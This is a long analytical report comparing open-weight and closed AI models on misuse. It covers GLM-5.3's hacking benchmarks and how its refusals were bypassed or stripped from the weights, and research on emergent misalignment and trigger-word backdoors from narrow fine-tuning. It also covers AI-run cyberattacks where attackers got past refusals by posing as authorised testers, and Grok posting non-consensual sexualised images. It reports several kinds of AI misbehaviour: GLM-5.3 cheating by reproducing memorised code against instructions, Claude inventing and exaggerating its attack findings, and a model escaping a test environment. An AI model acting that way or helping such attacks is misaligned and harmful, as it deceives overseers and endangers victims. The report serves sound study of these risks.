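A model that refuses all such work also refuses to help defenders, who need to build exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while investigating a break-in in July, after US models had declined to help.

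Closed models' safeguards fail too. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix those weaknesses for every user, whereas Z.ai can fix weaknesses in its downloadable models only on its own service. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer a reporter's questions about the model.

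### Two weeks of control over GLM-5.3

Z.ai was more careful with the next model. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and said that it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after security checks. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements come from further post-training. Z.ai calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" on its official page, *GLM-5.3*, and says that it developed faster than expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so only the speed can have surprised the company.

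By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's best model at finding known flaws, scoring 84.5% against 83.8% on a test called CyberGym. It was much worse at turning flaws into attacks, completing 130 exploit tasks in six hours against 247 for Anthropic's model. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that nobody had independently verified the results. There was some reason for caution, because Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI then found it well below Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test.

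For those two weeks, GLM-5.3 was in effect a closed model. Z.ai could retrain it or cancel publication, and only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. The company said it screened risky requests, monitored the model as it worked and trained it to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. The delay gave Z.ai's partners two weeks of exclusive use of GLM-5.3 to search for flaws, hardly enough time to write, test and distribute many fixes. By then, Project Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months.

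Z.ai argued that defensive tools of this kind should be available to small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and said its models had already found more than 2,400, including some in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. This is a serious argument against Anthropic's approach, since Project Glasswing let Anthropic decide who counted as a defender. But a maintainer can have a project scanned without having the model's weights, so the argument supports wide access more strongly than it supports publishing them.

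Once Z.ai published the weights, its screening, monitoring and verification covered only its own service, and a customer it turned away could download the model instead. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people used or modified the model. By 6 September, Hugging Face had counted about 410,000 downloads in a month, and other people had posted three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones.

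The licence gave Z.ai little legal recourse against misuse. Reports of its terms differ, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. A stricter licence would have given Z.ai grounds to sue people who broke its terms, but the company would first have had to identify them.

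GLM-5.3's size makes it hard to run. Its 753 billion weights, even at one byte each, would fill the memory of about ten processors that can each run gpt-oss-120b. Few people own such equipment, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out in response to more alarming readings of the release. The model's size is a bigger obstacle for casual users than for organised criminals or governments, who can buy or rent the hardware, and Z.ai also offers a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash.

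### Level with Mythos Preview and four months behind

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. CAISI estimated that it trailed the leading US systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's tests, in which GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview.

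Anthropic's main result comes from ExploitBench, a public test built around 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. This difference is too small to show that either model is better. In a harder internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved four, Mythos Preview six and Kimi K3 none.

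ExploitBench has produced some very different percentages, because most testers give partial credit for each stage of an attack.

| Tester | What the percentage counts | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Stages reached | 21% | – | – | 57% |
| UK AISI / CAISI | Stages reached | 24% | 32% | – | – |
| Z.ai | Stages reached, pooling three sets of results | 24% | 32% | 54% | – |
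| Anthropic | Attempts that ended in a complete exploit | – | – | 12% | 14% |

Kimi K3 scored 32% but never gained the ability to run code of its choice, which is the most serious outcome. Partial scores can therefore make a model look closer to a working attack than it is, and GLM-5.3's successes are more worrying for that reason. Z.ai reports 54% for GLM-5.3 and CAISI reports 57% for Mythos Preview. These scores fit Anthropic's finding that the two models are close, although pooling favours GLM-5.3.

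The two September findings are compatible. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, more than four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and closed models improved in the meantime. An open-weight model can therefore match Mythos Preview and still be about four months behind the best closed models. The date Z.ai published the weights also falls early in the period that AISI's figure for the lag would have implied.

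A gap remained in later tests. In late October, the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had seen from an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. In other tests, it repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory, which Irregular had told it not to do. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, treats these violations as separate from the attack scenarios, so they don't invalidate the three successes, but they are a reason to check how a model reached an answer before counting it as evidence of skill.

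### Anthropic's safeguard tests and its interest

Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's refusals. Simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated cases. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. When Anthropic altered a copy of GLM-5.3's weights to remove the refusals, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests and kept most of its ordinary abilities, much as gpt-oss had in OpenAI's test.

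Anthropic overstates its evidence when it says Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that the unaltered model refused direct requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did. But its refusals failed when people tried to bypass them, which matters more for an open-weight model than how often it refuses direct requests.

Anthropic sells closed models, and Tom's Hardware notes that it was considering a stock market listing. A finding that open weights are dangerous helps its business, especially when the open-weight model is cheaper to run. Z.ai, which had listed in Hong Kong in January, also had reasons to advertise how close it was to Anthropic. CAISI and Irregular support the general claim that GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The direct comparison with Mythos Preview depends more on Anthropic, which ran the tests and controls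 access to that model.

### From tests to harm

All these results come from tests. Kumari points out that Anthropic used isolated environments and attacked no live systems. AISI's simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure a route through it existed. A real company may have better protection, or may not have the chain of flaws an attacker needs.

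Anthropic also ran some more realistic tests. In one session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a user's computer when they visited a malicious page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from flaws already public, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. These experiments show that the models can help skilled people attack widely used software, but not how much they would help someone without those skills.

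Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can find many of the same flaws without a Mythos-class model, and that the security company Aisle claimed better results than Mythos in several tests. GLM-5.3 therefore adds less risk than its scores alone suggest, though people who can find such flaws by other means are usually experts already.

People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from such a model. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital needs longer. A writer in Lawfare doubts that anyone can keep dangerous models from bad actors for long and wants governments to focus on strengthening their defences. If that is right,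 a lag of a few months helps only organisations that can repair their systems in that time.

None of these tests or reports links GLM-5.3 to a real attack. This is weak reassurance, because Z.ai cannot see how people use private copies and a victim may never learn which model an attacker used. When Irregular's results came out, Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

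## The insecure-code experiments: when a user's fine-tuning changes more than intended

GLM-5.3's hacking ability matters mainly when someone decides to attack a target, but fine-tuning can also make a model harmful when nobody wants it to. In February 2025, researchers reported that models they had trained to write insecure code had begun to give harmful answers about marriage, boredom and how to run the world. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

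### Six thousand flawed programs

In January 2026, Nature published a fuller account by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The training set contained 6,000 ordinary requests for programming help, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, with no comment or warning. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file. The code copies the file but also lets everyone on the computer alter it.

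The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o on these examples, and it then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. They also asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. It suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman, and in other answers it praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. After discarding incoherent answers, the researchers counted anything below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did.

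Comparison models helped narrow down the cause. One was trained on secure code and did not become misaligned. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for the flaws, for instance for a security class. It didn't become broadly misaligned either, so the flawed code alone could not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent matters, because adding flaws looks malicious only when the user hasn't asked for them.

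The researchers trained the remaining comparison model to stop refusing harmful requests. It complied with those requests but did not give harmful answers to harmless ones. The insecure-code model could give harmful answers to harmless requests, yet it usually still refused openly harmful ones. Someone who fine-tuned a model this way and tested only its refusals would probably have judged it safe.

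Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular word, so a tester who didn't know the word could miss the problem.

### Smaller numbers on other questions and other models

The 20% comes from questions the researchers had selected because the answers were interesting. On a set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6%. A referee put the rate for every other model then in the study at about 3% or less, according to the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

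| Model trained on insecure code | Access | Eight selected questions | 48 questions fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | About 50% | – |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 20% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | Almost none | About 3% or less |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Open-weight | Below 10% | About 3% or less |

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the original study found the strongest effect in two models, one of which was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Other teams have since produced emergent misalignment in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Rates of misalignment rise when a question resembles the training data. For example, asking for answers as Python code made every insecure-code model more misaligned, including some that had seemed fine.

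The largest replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of the 12 open-weight models it tested, which had between 4 and 671 billion weights. The test asked models to complete 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what they would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship when it had been fine-tuned on secure code, but that it would reach for a gun when it had been fine-tuned on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as affected only if its insecure-code version did significantly worse than its secure-code version in both of two training runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest chat models, met that standard, and three other models did significantly worse in only one run.

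The two gpt-oss models never did, although each became less truthful in one of its two runs. Someone modifying these models who measured only hostility, or only truthfulness, would therefore have missed some of the damage.

Training on bad medical advice caused much more misalignment than training on insecure code. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on the medical advice became misaligned, though some of this is expected, because reckless health advice is close to what their test measures.

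The Nature referee also objected that nobody would fine-tune a working product on insecure code. No company would do so deliberately, but one might well train on a mixture in which some answers are wrong. OpenAI researchers tested such mixtures in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). With 6,000 examples in total, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were subtly incorrect, while for code it took three quarters. Subtle errors, which people are more likely to overlook, did slightly more harm than absurd ones.

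Almost all of this work uses training examples that another AI model wrote. When OpenAI's researchers used incorrect answers from people instead, broad misalignment mostly appeared alongside incoherence, which a company would probably notice. The experiments show that fine-tuning can accidentally cause broad misalignment, but not how often this happens to businesses with ordinary data.

### The "toxic persona" and its critics

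Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder* to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks the activity inside a network into components, 2.1 million in this case, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. They compared each component's activity before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 that had become more active. They then strengthened these one at a time to see which would change the model's behaviour.

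Ten components had a strong effect. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responds to lines spoken by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned versions behave better. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, and that training it on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them, along with that character's other habits.

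The misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code, a fiftieth of the original training set, reduced it to 0.1%. A similarly small amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though training on insecure code had caused it. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviour remained after longer retraining.

That result may not carry over to other models and data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then seemed at first to correct it with only 40 good examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. A modifier who tries a quick repair should therefore retest the model, preferably with questions unlike those in the repair data.

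Research on open-weight models gives OpenAI's account some support. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar components in four such models. Strengthening one of these components in an unaltered model raised its misalignment rate to up to 62%. They also searched a million documents from a public training corpus for text connected with these components, and found stories about villains and domination.

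In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a related pattern in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it is not yet a usable safeguard. In the same model, training on insecure code labelled as educational did at least as much harm as training on insecure code without the label, which goes against the original finding about intent.

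Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured how close 822 test questions were to the training data in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The closer a question was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Telling a model to act as an evil character produced no such pattern. When they switched the format of the training data between advice and code but kept the content the same, misalignment fell by about half.

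OpenAI's components clearly influence the behaviour, but the word "persona" may overstate how completely the model's character changes. Li and colleagues' result is more useful to someone about to fine-tune a model, because they can use it before training to identify which questions need the closest testing.

### Who has to test the altered model

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. A filter that looks for harmful text would not catch such examples.

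The effect of fine-tuning on safety is also hard to predict from its purpose. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 published medical models with general models of the same kind. Seven of the medical models committed fewer safety violations than their counterparts, the number expected by chance. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe, so a hospital couldn't have identified the safer models from the word "medical" in their descriptions.

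When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, as Betley and colleagues did with GPT-4o, the developer can inspect the training examples, test the resulting model and withdraw it. Inspecting the examples is the weakest of these checks. The same insecure code was harmful in one of Betley and colleagues' training sets and harmless in another, and OpenAI's researchers warn that incorrect data that looks innocent may get past a filter.

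Testing the finished model is more promising, especially when the test examines the model's internal activity. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the toxic-persona component became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though ordinary tests still found no misalignment. OpenAI can run that check on a customer's version of GPT-4o, but the customer can't because they never get the weights.

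The customer also has fewer ways to prevent the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their open-weight models throughout training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on one much smaller model, and it did fail for medical advice. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate copies, so with GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein could only make the training gentler, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

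So someone who modifies downloaded weights has better tools than a closed service's customer, but nobody requires them to use those tools. Alibaba does not learn when someone retrains its model or what data they use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer's safety tests apply to the version it tested, and that no mechanism ensures anyone tests altered versions before people use them. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a free research tool for measuring and repairing this kind of damage, says the person who did the fine-tuning is best placed to do both.

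That division of responsibility seems right. The modifier chose the data, has both the original and the modified model, and is often the only person who knows that anything changed. Alibaba could not have tested a modification that did not yet exist, though it can warn modifiers and publish the tests it used. The law on modifiers is only now being developed, so for most of them testing has been voluntary.

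Some modifiers leave no evidence that they tested anything. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which studies how to repair fine-tuned models, drew its examples from Hugging Face, and only some of their descriptions included safety notes. An organisation that reuses such a model has to decide whether to deploy, block or repair it without full information on how the modifier trained it. A modifier who wrote no safety notes may still have run tests, but a person choosing a model cannot know that. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which the publisher of a model would state whether anyone had retested it after each change and compared it with the original. A checklist helps people who download the model themselves, but it does little for a patient who doesn't know that a hospital's chat service uses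 a fine-tuned model, or for someone who downloads a variant of a variant after the first modifier's notes have been lost.

### Whether open weights help outsiders find the fault

Supporters of open weights can reply that openness is how such failures come to light, and the later research largely supports them. Betley and colleagues used Qwen to watch the misalignment develop during training and to show that it also arises in a model without post-training. Vetter, Nadaf and Li, each working with colleagues, needed access to a model's internals and did not have to ask a developer's permission. Their disagreement is also valuable. If GPT-4o had been the only model available, outsiders could not have checked OpenAI's explanation against the model's internal activity.

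The argument is weaker on how people found the fault. Outside researchers found the clearest early case in a closed OpenAI model, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service with computing credits from the company. OpenAI's staff then produced the leading explanation by studying weights that no outsider could see. A fine-tuning service was enough for the discovery, and the effect was strongest in the most capable models of the time, which were closed. Outsiders can now study it in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model that shows it strongly, if they can afford the hardware to train a model with 671 billion weights.

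Explaining a model's behaviour sometimes requires its training data as well as its weights. Vetter and colleagues could trace the villains back to particular kinds of text only because they had a public training corpus, which few open-weight models come with.

An explanation also has to reach the people who hold the altered models. OpenAI could check every customer's version of GPT-4o for the toxic persona and repair or withdraw the ones that showed it. A university team that works out how to repair a faulty variant of Qwen can only publish the method and hope that people realise their own copy is affected.

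## Computer attacks run through hosted and through self-run models

In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group of hackers using its closed model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. When hackers use a downloaded model to run an attack, no company is watching. But in the cases people cite as examples of this, the hackers either used a hosted model or left too little evidence to tell which kind they used.

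### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsors a group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

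The hackers used Claude Code, a programming tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer. They got past the model's refusals by presenting the attack as legitimate security work, and no single request showed the whole operation. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one typical stage, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

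Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September because the activity had lasted so long, though its report doesn't give a starting date. Over the next ten days, the company traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began developing ways to catch such attacks earlier.

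Banning the group's accounts cut it off from Claude but could not remove it from networks it had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the hackers had passed their access to other teams, and only the victims could shut those teams out. The group also kept its own software, which relied mostly on freely available security tools, and could try connecting that software to another model.

Outside researchers doubted how autonomous the campaign was. It still needed significant human work, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Anthropic based its percentage on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It can see only what people do with Claude, so its logs would not show time the hackers spent building their software or working with other tools. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such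 as by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. The report names no victims, gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state and includes no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic had the logs and was admitting that its safeguards had failed, so its basic account is credible, but the percentage is less reliable.

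### The attack on Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Dream had found an online archive of 1,395 files that the attackers' software had produced. The company had not run the AI model used in the attack or defended the victim.

The files record a four-day operation in early July in which up to eight AI agents worked at once. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents compromised 85 government accounts, copied more than 2,500 personnel records and moved on to connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The agents relied on familiar weaknesses, such as predictable passwords, rather than undisclosed software flaws.

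Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the next day that AI-assisted attacks from overseas had hit government agencies in July. Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, report that the ministry's monitoring units had detected the activity and that warnings to agencies began on 20 July, about two weeks after the operation in Dream's files ended. The ministry described a mix of manual work and AI agents, whereas Dream called the attack nearly autonomous. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says that no other security company has corroborated a link to a Chinese state body. Dream itself did not claim such a link.

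Nobody has publicly established which model ran the attack or on whose servers. Tom's Hardware reports that Dream's researchers could not determine the model. The files identify only Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source *agent frameworks*, which are software that lets a language model use tools and carry out long tasks. Anyone can download these frameworks, but the model they send requests to may be closed or open-weight, and may run on a company's servers or the attacker's own.

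Several reports blurred this distinction. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had used open-source AI models, and TechRadar described the eight agents as eight open-source models. Dream's term, "public AI models", could include closed models, because the public can use those too.

The attackers got past the model's refusals by claiming that they had permission to test the systems. This is weak evidence that the model was hosted, since someone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals altogether. An unaltered download would also refuse some requests, and lying to it takes less effort than retraining it.

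If the attackers used a hosted model, the host could have seen their requests and closed their account. If they ran the model themselves, only they could have stopped the agents, and Taiwan's agencies could only have defended their own systems. Because the model is unknown, no developer or host has had to explain anything. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* names Peter Steinberger and Nous Research, the makers of the two frameworks, but lists only unnamed "large language model developers" for the model.

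### Open weights on the developer's servers

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a clearer case in July 2026. A Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai connected Hermes to DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, but the hacker used the company's own programming interface instead of running the model independently, so DeepSeek could have monitored or blocked the requests.

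The hacker tried to break into more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly through the agent. DeepSeek's model searched for vulnerable systems, dropped an approach that wasn't working and chose a new one without further instructions, but all its attempted break-ins failed. The confirmed successes came from manual work, through which the hacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems elsewhere.

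Unit 42 found all this because the agent made a mistake. In response to a command, it exposed the hacker's entire working directory to the internet, including target lists, access keys and session logs.

The hacker had also tried American models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that, before Unit 42 contacted it, it had disabled an account it believed was connected to the campaign. Unit 42 reports no similar action by DeepSeek.

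Two other reports do not establish that the attackers ran an open-weight model on private hardware. Tenable describes an extortion operation called JADEPUFFER, in which an AI agent recovered from a failed step within 31 seconds, but does not name the model. Trend Micro, drawing on leaked conversations, reports that a group used an AI agent to help compromise six Mexican government bodies around the start of 2026.

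That is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Victims usually can't tell which model produced the traffic that reaches their network. Without a host's logs, investigators depend on finding files the attacker left behind.

### Saxe's case for monitoring as a deterrent

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and computer security, thinks in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hackers have had good reason to avoid hosted models. Even if an attacker opens fake accounts and persuades a model to help, the provider still logs every request. If the provider later discovers the attacker, it can read the logs and learn the methods, aims and targets of the whole operation. Saxe believes this risk helped to limit attackers' use of AI agents in the months before GLM-5.2 came out.

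Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed the risk. It was the first open-weight model widely considered able to carry out long tasks by itself, and an attacker can run it privately on eight high-end processors. He expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords.

The GTG-1002 case supports the first part of the argument. Anthropic used its records to reconstruct the campaign and warn the targets, which it could not have done if the group had run a model itself. But the group had got into several organisations before Anthropic acted, and monitoring deters attackers only if they expect someone to read the logs in time to stop them.

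Saxe's argument fits the hacker in Zhuhai less well. This person tried to avoid some observers by sending requests to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through an intermediary and limiting what Codex stored locally. But the hacker sent requests directly to DeepSeek, even though the agent's targets were in China. Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose the most permissive model available. If so, refusals and account bans influenced the choice more than the existence of logs did. The choice seems to depend on whether the hacker expects a particular host to act on what it sees.

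Nobody can count the attackers whom monitoring deterred, because they leave no record, but a substantial number were not deterred. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure excludes attackers Anthropic missed, and it may count some people more than once because one person can open several accounts.

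Logs are also a more reliable record of what an attacker did than of who the attacker was. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that criminals buy stolen access keys for AI services from one another. A provider that catches someone using a stolen key may learn what they attacked and how, but the account belongs to an innocent customer. If the provider closes it, the attacker only has to buy another key.

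Running a model privately also has drawbacks. A commenter on Saxe's post was surprised that DeepSeek's earlier V4 models had not become as popular with attackers as Claude Code. The commenter suggested that large models are hard to set up and that using an outside host is risky because hosts monitor too. A criminal host would spare attackers the setup, but it could still see their plans, though it would have little reason to call the police.

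Self-run agents can also expose an operation. The archive from the Taiwan attack and the hacker's directory in Zhuhai both contained detailed records produced by AI agents. An attacker who runs both the model and the agent keeps such records on private machines, where a mistake or a theft can reveal them. Saxe is right that a provider cannot see private use, but defenders can still learn about an operation from the attacker's files and the victim's network. These sources are less dependable than a provider's monitoring, and they do not let a company cut off the model during the attack.

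Saxe concludes that governments and AI companies should worry less about keeping the best closed models from attackers and more about getting them to defenders. His argument is strongest where closed models are actively monitored. If attackers can get a similar model privately, withholding a monitored one from hospitals and security companies mostly hurts defenders. His argument is weaker when a closed model can do much more than any open-weight one, because attackers cannot download an equivalent.

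### Why incident counts mislead

It is tempting to count the known attacks of each kind and conclude that the structure with more of them attracts more misuse. But the number of known attacks depends on how many took place and on how likely each was to become known:

$$\frac{K_c}{K_s} = \frac{N_c}{N_s} \times \frac{p_c}{p_s}$$

Here $N_c$ and $N_s$ are the numbers of attacks through closed models and with self-run models, and $p_c$ and $p_s$ are the shares of those attacks that someone discovers, links to the right kind of model and publishes. $K_c$ and $K_s$ are the numbers of attacks that meet all three conditions. Published records give only $K_c$ and $K_s$, and in the invented example below, very different situations produce the same values of both.

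| Situation | Kind of model | Attacks | Share that becomes known | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closed | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| A | Self-run | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| B | Closed | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| B | Self-run | 200 | 4% | 8 |

Attackers use self-run models twice as often as closed ones in situation A and half as often in situation B. Someone who saw only the totals of 40 and 8 could not tell which situation was real. Even the true numbers would not show which kind of model is riskier per user unless we also knew how many people use each, and nobody can count private users of open-weight models.

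The share of attacks that becomes known is probably higher for closed models, since their developers have logs to search, but it also varies between companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers only operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and chose to report. CyberScoop reports that these included an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. In a count of published cases, a company that searches its logs carefully and reports what it finds will look worse than one that never searches.

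Commercial interests also affect what gets published. Anthropic can present a disrupted attack as evidence that its monitoring works. Dream, Palo Alto Networks and Tenable sell protection against attacks, so they benefit when new and alarming attacks get attention.

Some records are wrong about what the AI did. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says that the hacker used DeepSeek to compromise systems autonomously. But Unit 42 found that the agent's attempts had failed and that the successful attacks were manual. Tenable's total of seven incidents also includes one that was not misuse, because a model escaped from a test environment with no attacker involved.

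Collecting more reports does not remove these biases. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026), an overview from the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, draws on 385 publicly available reports, so it can leave out whatever their publishers missed or kept private. Incident databases could at least record separately the agent software, the model, the host and how each attack was discovered. For the Taiwan attack, both the model and the host would be listed as unknown.

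## Sexual images made without consent: Grok and downloadable image generators

In late December 2025, Grok, the closed model of Elon Musk's company xAI, began editing photographs to undress the people in them. It posted the results publicly on Musk's social network X, so outsiders could count them, whereas investigators usually learn about computer attacks from private logs or files left behind by mistake. People also make images like Grok's on small websites, some of which appear to use open-weight models, but nobody has a comparable count of the images made there.

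### Eleven days on X

Grok has its own account on X, and users instruct it by mentioning it in a post. xAI added an image-editing feature on 29 December, according to The Independent. Users could then ask Grok to edit a photo of a real person to put them in a bikini or remove their clothes, and Grok would post the altered picture. Users needed no special software, and the people in the photos were not asked for their consent.

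Three groups measured what followed. AI Forensics, a European watchdog group, began its study with posts from the last week of December, Computer Weekly reports. The New York Times published its own count in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). The third estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, and is reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

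| Who counted | Material | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those images were of people presenting as women |
| The New York Times | 4.4 million images posted by Grok | Nine days | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images | 11 days | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised images of adults or children |

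CCDH used AI to help sort its sample and classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualised. It then applied that share to everything Grok had produced:

$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

Because the sample was so large, chance could shift the result by only about 1%. CCDH's estimate that some 23,000 of the images showed children is less exact. It implies about 101 such images in the sample, so with sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

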